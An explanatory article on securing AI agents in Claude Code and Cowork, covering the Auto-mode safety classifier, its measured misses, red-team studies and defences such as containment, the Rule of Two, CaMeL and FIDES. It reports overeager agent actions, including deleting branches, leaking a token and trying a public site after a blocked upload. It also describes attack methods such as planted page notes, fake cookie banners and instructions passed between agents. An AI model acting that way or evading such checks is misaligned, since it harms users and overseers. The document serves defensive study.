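By default, Claude Code's classifier trusts only the project folder and the code repositories connected to it. It treats every other destination as external until someone adds it to the settings. Many of the classifier's rules concern programming, but one in Anthropic's documentation also suits office work. That rule blocks sensitive details in anything Claude writes to other people or shared systems, unless the user authorized those details for that recipient.

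The rules define consent narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and permission for one destructive action doesn't normally cover the next. Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier should block deployment until the user lifts the restriction, even if Claude decides that the review has happened. The classifier finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action, not by storing them as permanent rules, so a limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space.

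### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason, or at least the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the decision. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

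After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. This prevents an agent from trying variations of an action until one is allowed. If the user approves the prompted action, Auto mode resumes. Anthropic says that Claude similarly looks for a safer route or asks the user in Cowork, and returns to approval for each step if the blocks continue. Anthropic gives no thresholds for Cowork.

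A mistaken block usually costs a retry, not the whole task. It could cost more in a scheduled run with nobody there to answer.

### What changes in a browser

The effect of a click depends on the page, so the check in Cowork also uses the latest screenshot when Claude works in a browser or on the whole computer. If the screenshot shows a button labelled "Cancel order", the classifier can compare that label with the manager's request to look up a delivery date.

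The screenshot also gives the classifier some of the outside text that Anthropic otherwise withholds from it. If a planted note is visible on the supplier's page, it will appear in the screenshot and might mislead the classifier more easily. If the note is invisible, Claude may still read it in the page's underlying text, while the screenshot shows an ordinary order page. One screenshot also doesn't show what happened several pages earlier.

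According to the Claude Code documentation, the classifier lets Claude in Chrome open an address that the user named, but blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another site. Anthropic reported that no browser attacks on Opus 5 succeeded with both the classifier and the probes in use, so the result doesn't show how many attacks the classifier stopped by itself.

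### False alarms, misses and overeager actions

A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is an action it allows but should have blocked. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch honest mistakes and overeager actions, in which Claude tries to help but goes beyond what the user asked, with no attacker involved. In past incidents at the company, Claude deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction and uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. In an office, an agent asked for a status update might also close every Asana task that looks finished.

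Anthropic published these results in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6:

| What Anthropic measured | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calls wrongly blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| Real overeager actions missed | 52 | 6.6% (about 3) | 17% (about 9) |
| Synthetic exfiltration attempts missed | 1,000 | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

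The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. It reduces false alarms by releasing harmless actions, but it increases misses when it releases harmful ones, and it can't catch any that the first stage allowed. In these tests, it correctly released about 810 harmless calls and wrongly released 39 exfiltration attempts. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for a tool that people use all day, since a mode that blocked one harmless call in 12 would soon lead many of them to switch to Skip.

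The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and Claude prepares to overwrite the project's history. The classifier identifies this as destructive but treats the vague request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

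Even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real catches. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, then in 10,000 calls the classifier would catch about eight of the 10 overeager ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Five out of six blocks would be mistakes, and users might get into the habit of telling Claude to go ahead anyway.

### The August 2026 tests

In the study where 1,053 professional testers each saw one dangerous command, the testers blocked 143 of the commands and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier did equally well early and late in a session. The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, so together they would have blocked 943. This is strong evidence that the classifier is better than an inattentive reviewer at spotting clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier blocked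 in the same study, so we can't judge how much it would disrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the Auto sessions. Auto may account for some of the difference, but the users who chose it may also have had different tasks or habits.

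Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier, mainly by telling it more about the environment. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks matters more than the 7% figure, because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate on them is a poor guide to how often the classifier fails in normal use.

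Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios 10 times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Auto mode. Without Auto mode's safeguards, the same attacks succeeded against these models only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. The test therefore shows that the models resisted these attacks very well, but it provides hardly any evidence about the classifier, because there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop.

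Auto-review, OpenAI's comparable mode for Codex, had more attacks to stop. It cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, so the test didn't cover the safeguards in either company's Chrome extension.

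### Why another test found 81% misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) reported a far worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches and restarting a service. Each prompt had a clear purpose but left some doubt about which items Claude should change, how many, or how risky the change was. Items Claude was allowed to change could be right next to items it had no permission to touch.

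Claude made 253 changes in these sessions. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Opus judged whether each change went beyond the request, and people verified its judgments. The published figures give these counts:

| Type of change | Classifier reviewed it | File edit that skipped the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went too far, blocked | 27 | 0 | 27 |
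| Went too far, allowed | 64 | 51 | 115 |
| Within the request, blocked | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Within the request, allowed | 47 | 42 | 89 |

Claude Code let through 115 of the 142 changes that went too far, or 81%. Of these, 51 were edits to project files, which Claude Code allows without consulting the classifier. Claude often made these edits when the command it would normally have used was missing. The classifier reviewed the other 91 changes that went too far and missed 64 of them, or 70.3%. It also wrongly blocked 22 of 69 legitimate changes.

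Anthropic's 17% and this 81% measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of overeager actions from its employees' work that the classifier missed. Ji and colleagues tested cases designed to be hard, and they counted harm from actions the classifier never reviewed as well as from those it wrongly allowed. Their test also came before the August improvements, so neither figure is a good estimate of the current miss rate.

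Still, the harder test supports Anthropic's finding that the classifier struggles with consent. The classifier also missed a larger share of the overreach when the request concerned a single item (94.4%) than when it concerned the largest group (77.6%). By the same logic, it would be less likely to flag an agent for closing one wrong Asana task than for closing 40.

Letting file edits through is easier to justify in programming, where version control keeps earlier copies, than in a manager's folder of notes, which may have no such history. Anthropic says Auto in Cowork covers connectors, plugins, browser use and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites". That list doesn't include edits to local files. Permanent deletion still requires the user's permission, but overwriting a paragraph can also lose information.

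### Harm that the request doesn't show

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which normally removes temporary files but in one project deletes the source code and its history.

Researchers built a system that first runs each command in a sandbox, sends a reviewing model a report of the changes, and undoes them all if the model rejects them. When harmful behavior was hidden inside a tool, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was Auto mode, but with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result doesn't measure the check that Claude's users get. Willison had a related worry about the Trajectory Labs result and suggested testing an attack that uses a malicious software package.

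Later tests have found several ways past this kind of check. Anthropic describes the classifier as "a second gate" behind the permission system and tells administrators to use fixed deny rules for anything that must never run. Its documentation also says that Auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The classifier is best treated as a way to reduce mistakes, not as the only protection for a bank account.

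### From code to Notion, Asana and web pages

Anthropic has not published error rates for the classifier in Cowork. It says it used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen Auto in all its products, and that the check can miss risky actions.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the closest direct test in *Ajar*. They ran Auto mode in Claude Code, but on simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tasks. For tasks with known solutions, they generated thousands of tool calls that the tasks didn't need and recorded which ones Auto mode would allow. In one task, a landlord sends a letter raising the rent, and the agent has to change the standing payment to 1,200. Auto mode allowed this change and correctly blocked attempts to set the payment to 0 or 0.01.

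Auto was lenient overall. It allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by harm, compared with 8% to 13% for the four other defenses. It blocked only 4 to 8 of the 316 calls that the agent was entitled to make, but turning it on reduced the share of completed tasks from 92.4% to 89.0%.

The 30% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because many of the excess calls were harmless. Checking a bank balance counts as excess if the job doesn't require it, and Anthropic didn't design Auto to block that. But harmless calls don't explain the whole result, because Auto still allowed 28% when the researchers gave the most serious actions 81 times the weight of a simple read.

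Auto would also have permitted the actions needed for 74 of 581 planted attacks, or about 13%. The other defenses permitted between 3% and 8% of a slightly larger set. The researchers used the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to make Claude propose each call, so these weren't successful attacks. In normal runs, the attack they tried failed even without a defense. The 13% indicates what could happen if a future injection got past the model's training, which is when the classifier matters most.

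The researchers also found that Auto allowed every call they tried when the instruction to make it was in the user's message. This is consistent with a classifier that treats the user's words as consent. It also suggests that Auto may offer little protection when a user pastes in an attacker's prompt, as an Anthropic employee did in the company's phishing test.

Comments in Notion and Asana should be easier for the classifier to review than programming actions in one respect, because the tool call contains the whole comment. But the call doesn't show who will read the comment. For code, Anthropic addressed this by telling the classifier whether a repository is public. The equivalent for Notion would be to look up who can open the page before Claude adds anything to it.

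The manager can supply some of that missing information in the request, for example by writing "Post the delivery date and task status, but nothing else from my notes, because the supplier can read this page." This gives both Claude and the classifier the limits on what the page may contain. The classifier may still fail to recognize a sentence from the notes, because it never receives the file that contains them.

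## Limits that do not depend on the agent's judgment

If the agent can't open the manager's private notes, it can't copy text from them into a Notion page, so no classifier is needed to detect that text. A limit like this holds even when an injection has fully succeeded. But every such limit also blocks some legitimate work, in this case any task that requires the notes.

### The argument for containment

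In May 2026, Anthropic argued for such limits, which it calls containment. An agent's risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage grows whenever someone gives the agent more access. Any defense based on a model's judgment will sometimes fail. Anthropic therefore advises developers to limit what the agent can access before working on the model's behavior.

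Two of the company's own incidents support this advice: the phishing test, in which an employee ran an attacker's prompt, and the upload of Cowork files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic says the model couldn't help in either case because nothing looked abnormal. In the phishing test, blocking unknown network destinations or keeping the credentials file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the theft, whoever had written the instruction.

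Containment can also reduce interruptions. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that limited file writes to the project folder and blocked network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

Connectors weaken this argument. Anthropic designed Cowork's virtual machine so that a compromised Claude could damage only the chosen folder, but says this holds only "until the user adds connectors". Connector calls don't pass through the sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes a similar problem with email. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

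OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take. Connectors therefore need limits beyond the credential, set in the service itself, in the list of tools, or in what a single session may combine.

### Five limits and the work they prevent

| Limit | Path it closes | Work it prevents |
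|---|---|---|
| Read-only connectors | Leaks and damage through edits, comments and messages | Posting the status page and the 12 comments |
| A separate account with few shared pages | Theft of anything else the manager can open | Finding useful material outside the project |
| Approved web domains | Visits to an attacker's own website | Following a lead to a site nobody listed |
| A browser without imported logins | Misuse of the manager's other accounts | Looking up anything behind a login |
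| Separate sessions for reading and writing | Outside web text steering the session that can write | Adapting the update to unexpected details on the page |

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends read-only connectors as the default, because a connector that can post to Slack as the user gives an attacker a way to send data out. With read-only access to Notion and Asana, the agent could still draft all 13 items for the manager to paste in. But it could also read private pages and leak them through the browser, so read-only access works best when the agent has no web access.

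According to Anthropic, Cowork's virtual machine can also connect a folder as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The status update only needs to read the manager's notes, so read-only access to that folder is enough.

A separate account is probably the most useful limit for connectors, because Notion and Asana enforce it themselves. If the company creates an account with access only to this project, the agent's search can't turn up old salary discussions. Colleagues can also tell from the name which comments the agent wrote. The account has to be a full Notion member, though, so it can still open pages shared with the whole workspace. Someone also has to share each new project page with the account.

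Restricting the browser to approved sites is safer than blocking dangerous ones, because any site the administrator forgets stays blocked. Administrators should also test their lists. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* (2026) recommends blocking password managers and billing pages in Claude in Chrome, but notes that the blocklist did not appear to restrict access when PromptArmor tried it. Anthropic may have fixed this since the guide was last updated in June. Even a working list doesn't stop the agent from typing private text into a form on an approved site.

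A browser with no logins is enough if the supplier shows delivery dates to anyone with an order number. Otherwise the manager can sign in by hand to the supplier's site alone, which leaves only that account open to misuse.

In PromptArmor's strictest configuration, an administrator applies most of these limits together, removing connectors, skills, plugins and the sandbox's network access. The agent can still work in a local folder, create files and search the web, but it cannot read the Asana tasks or post anything about them.

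### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies want to give up that much. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to decide which access to remove. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

"Agents Rule of Two" (Meta, 2025) recommends that an agent have at most two of these three capabilities within a session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. If a task needs all three and can't continue in a new session with a fresh context, the agent shouldn't work without human approval or another reliable check.

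Meta gives the example of an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The developer can let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, run it without real private data, allow replies only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Any one of these measures breaks the attack.

The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it is better suited to an agent that works in Notion and Asana because property C also covers changes that don't leak data.

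Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change has to be permanent because a malicious instruction from the web stays in the agent's context. If the agent regained the ability to send messages, it could act on that instruction while it has access to private data.

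Meta says the rule doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes or false information in an agent's answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Blind confirmation matters because the rule relies on human approval for tasks with all three properties, and the experiments on approval suggest that people miss much of what they should refuse.

### How CaMeL keeps outside text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, tries to keep all three properties by controlling how they interact. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern from 2023, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design. Applied to the status update, it would work like this:

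1. A planning model receives the manager's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that reads the tasks, opens the supplier's page, extracts the date, creates the Notion page and posts the comments.
2. Separate software runs the program. It stores the supplier's page under a name such as `order_page`, and the planning model never sees the contents.
3. A second model reads the page and returns the date. It has no tools, so an instruction on the page can't make it send anything.
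4. The software records where each piece of data came from and what it contributed to. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a security policy.

A planted note on the supplier's page can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without reading the note. Researchers call this control-flow integrity. The note might still get the second model to return a false date, which the program would then post 13 times.

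The policy in step 4 guards against a different danger, that the planned steps move the wrong data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL attaches labels called capabilities to data from untrusted sources and uses these labels in its policies. For example, a company could forbid the program from putting text from the manager's notes on a page that the supplier can open.

CaMeL's limits make the agent less flexible. The planning model has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool. CaMeL also can't handle a request such as "do whatever the Asana tasks say", because the steps come from text that the planning model isn't allowed to read.

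### Labels that show who may read the data

Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, relaxes this restriction. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe two labels that the system attaches to data. One says whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece is. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

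readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose the manager and Ana may read the project notes, and the manager, Ana and the supplier may read the Asana tasks. Then only the manager and Ana may read a summary that draws on both.

The system checks each tool call before running it. An action with consequences, such as deleting a task, must come from a planner that has seen only trusted data. A call that sends data out must either meet the same condition or go only to recipients who are allowed to read that data. If an injection told the agent to send the summary to the supplier, the call would fail both checks. If the manager asked for it directly and the planner had read nothing untrusted, the system would treat the disclosure as the manager's decision and allow it.

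Unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner is allowed to read a stored page. Once it does, the system treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and requires a person to approve consequential actions.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent on top of FIDES that takes the labels into account when planning. It can also ask the user to endorse a text as trustworthy. If an email contains 10 to-do items, one endorsement replaces 10 separate approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

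This saving depends on people endorsing the right texts. The researchers counted how often the agent would have to ask, and assumed that a person would approve its requests in the tasks it completed. A manager who endorses an Asana task containing an invisible instruction would allow every action that follows, whereas separate approvals would at least give the manager several chances to notice the problem.

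### What the protection costs in completed tasks

According to Kolluri and colleagues, the 2025 systems reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the comparison unfair because the unprotected agents counted as successful even when a real product would have stopped to ask for approval.

The drawbacks of these limits vary widely across later studies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on what agents may delegate, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent assigns professional tasks to four specialists. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a screen.

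| Study | Condition | Loss in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *Bounded Agents* | All limits enforced | 13.9 percentage points |
| *Bounded Agents* | Simulated human approval for some blocked actions | 8.6 points |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Average of five models | 21.6 points |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | The two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 | 13.4 points |
| Foerster and colleagues | One attempt at 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do unprotected | 72% of those tasks |
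| Foerster and colleagues | Best of five attempts at the same tasks | 43% of those tasks |

The drawback is much greater on a screen because the planner has to write the whole program without seeing the screen. It must prepare for a cookie banner, a login page or a button in an unexpected place. The programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. The best-of-five result also overstates practical performance, since it assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked. It also assumes that the task can be repeated, but a manager whose agent has just posted 12 comments can't simply run it four more times.

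Screen agents also remain vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker puts a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The agent's program already includes a step for closing cookie banners, so the agent clicks the fake one and is taken to the attacker's website. The researchers tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but their attacks got past both.

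The measured security benefit depends on the model. In tests with several cooperating agents, giving each one CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of this improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 only 1.5% of the time and never against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the GPT-5.5 result may only reflect the particular attacks tested. For the strongest models, the main reason to accept CaMeL's drawbacks is therefore protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Those drawbacks may be worth accepting for an agent that makes payments, but they are harder to justify for one that writes status updates.

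### Chrome's limits by website

Google uses a less restrictive design for the agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, which limit each task to relevant origins (roughly, website addresses). The agent may read pages from the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from the read-writable set. Chrome can withhold content from other origins, including another company's advertisement embedded in an approved page, from the model.

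In Chrome, when the agent tries to visit a new site, a separate component decides whether the site is relevant to the task. This component doesn't see web content, so instructions planted in a page can't reach it directly. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known, public addresses.

For the status update, the agent would need to read and type on the supplier's site but would have no reason to open the payroll system. A planted note could not make the agent open payroll unless the component wrongly classified it as relevant. The note could still cause the agent to misuse the supplier's forms.

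Chrome enforces the list of sites with ordinary code, but a model helps to decide what goes on it. The limit is therefore firmer than training the agent to behave well, but less firm than a list that an administrator writes. Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limits to sites relevant to the task, but didn't say whether Chrome had added the read-only set. Neither account gives the number of tasks that the limits prevent.

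### The status update in two sessions

A company can get some of these benefits without CaMeL by splitting the status update.

The browsing session receives the order number and opens the supplier's site. It has no connectors, no folder, and no logins except the supplier's if the site requires one. It returns three fields:

- the order number, which must match the one it received
- the delivery date, which must be a real date within the next year
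- the status, which must be "on time", "delayed", "delivered" or "ask a person"

The writing session receives these fields, reads the notes and the Asana tasks, and posts the Notion page and comments. It has no browser, web search or web fetch, and its sandbox can't connect to the internet.

The strict fields matter because splitting work between agents can let an attacker's instructions pass from one agent to another. Anthropic suggests having a helper agent read untrusted content and return structured facts, but warns that the main agent may trust the helper's output too much. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this risk with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept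 to their plans, but the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email as well as the Slack message.

The researchers fixed this by giving the agents separate channels for instructions and data, with software that rejects any instruction containing tool output. After this change, no attack in their tests succeeded. On AssetOpsBench, the fix lowered the task completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

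If the manager pasted a free-text answer from the browsing session into the writing session, Claude would similarly receive the supplier's text as the manager's own words. Auto's check might not help, because it readily accepts instructions in the user's message. A date and a choice of four words are too restricted to contain an instruction. Ordinary code or the manager should check the fields, because the agent that read the page may already be following an attacker's instructions.

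| Attack | One session | Two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's page makes the agent type the notes into a form | Open | Closed, because the browsing session has no notes |
| The supplier's page makes the agent post the notes in Notion | Open | Closed, because the fields can't carry the instruction |
| The supplier's page makes the agent cancel the order | Open if signed in | Open if signed in |
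| The supplier's page gives a false delivery date | Open | Open |
| Text in an Asana task sends the notes to a website | Open | Closed, because the writing session has no web access |
| Text in an Asana task makes the agent copy the notes to a shared page | Open | Open |
| Text in an Asana task makes the agent add an image whose address contains the notes | Open | Open if Notion loads the image |

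The single session had 12 possible paths for stolen data by the earlier count. The writing session has two, because text in the notes or in Asana can still cause a leak through an edit to a shared page or task.

Under Meta's rule, the browsing session has properties A and C. The writing session has B and C, and it also has A because outside collaborators and public forms can add text to Asana. Someone therefore still needs to approve its 13 writes, ideally in one preview. Another session could first reduce each task to its number, due date and status, so that the writing session never reads the comments. The page would then show that a task is late but leave out the reason, which is what most readers want to know.

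The false date needs a different remedy. The manager could compare it with the supplier's confirmation email, or have "according to the supplier's website on Monday" added to the page so that colleagues know how far to trust the date.

Cowork supports only part of this arrangement directly. According to Anthropic, users can choose which connectors are available in each conversation, so the browsing session is easy to set up. But the switches that Anthropic describes for web search and the two browsers apply to a whole organization, so an owner can't use them to remove web access from the writing session alone. For a single order, the manager can get the same protection by looking up the date and typing it in, so automating the split makes more sense for someone who tracks 40 orders.

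### Recovering from a mistake

Since some paths stay open, a company also needs to find out what happened and reverse what it can. Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can send records of Cowork's tool calls, file access and human approvals to their own monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such data. The approval records help show whether the manager accepted a bad comment or Claude posted it without asking. Anthropic says these records don't replace audit logs for compliance, and it offers a separate interface for retrieving whole sessions. Investigators will probably need the whole session, because a log of authorized calls doesn't show which sentence in an Asana task caused them.

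Berschadski says that Chrome's browsing history marks pages the agent opened in the background. An employee can therefore tell the agent's visits from their own.

If something looks wrong, the manager should stop the task first and then disconnect the affected service, both in Claude and in the service's own settings. For a browser task, the manager should also sign out of the website, which normally ends the login session the agent was using. Administrators who remove a domain from the approved list also have to end any session that is already running, because Anthropic applies network settings when a session starts.

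Disconnecting prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones. Notion's page history can restore text that the agent overwrote, a backup can restore a damaged file, and a company can replace a stolen password. Canceling an order may depend on the supplier's goodwill. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read, notes that an attacker has copied, or a list of clients that has leaked.

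The manager can use these differences to decide what to supervise. If only colleagues can open the Notion page, the agent could update it unattended, because someone can restore the previous version. The 12 Asana comments are worth reading before the agent posts them, because colleagues may act on them immediately.
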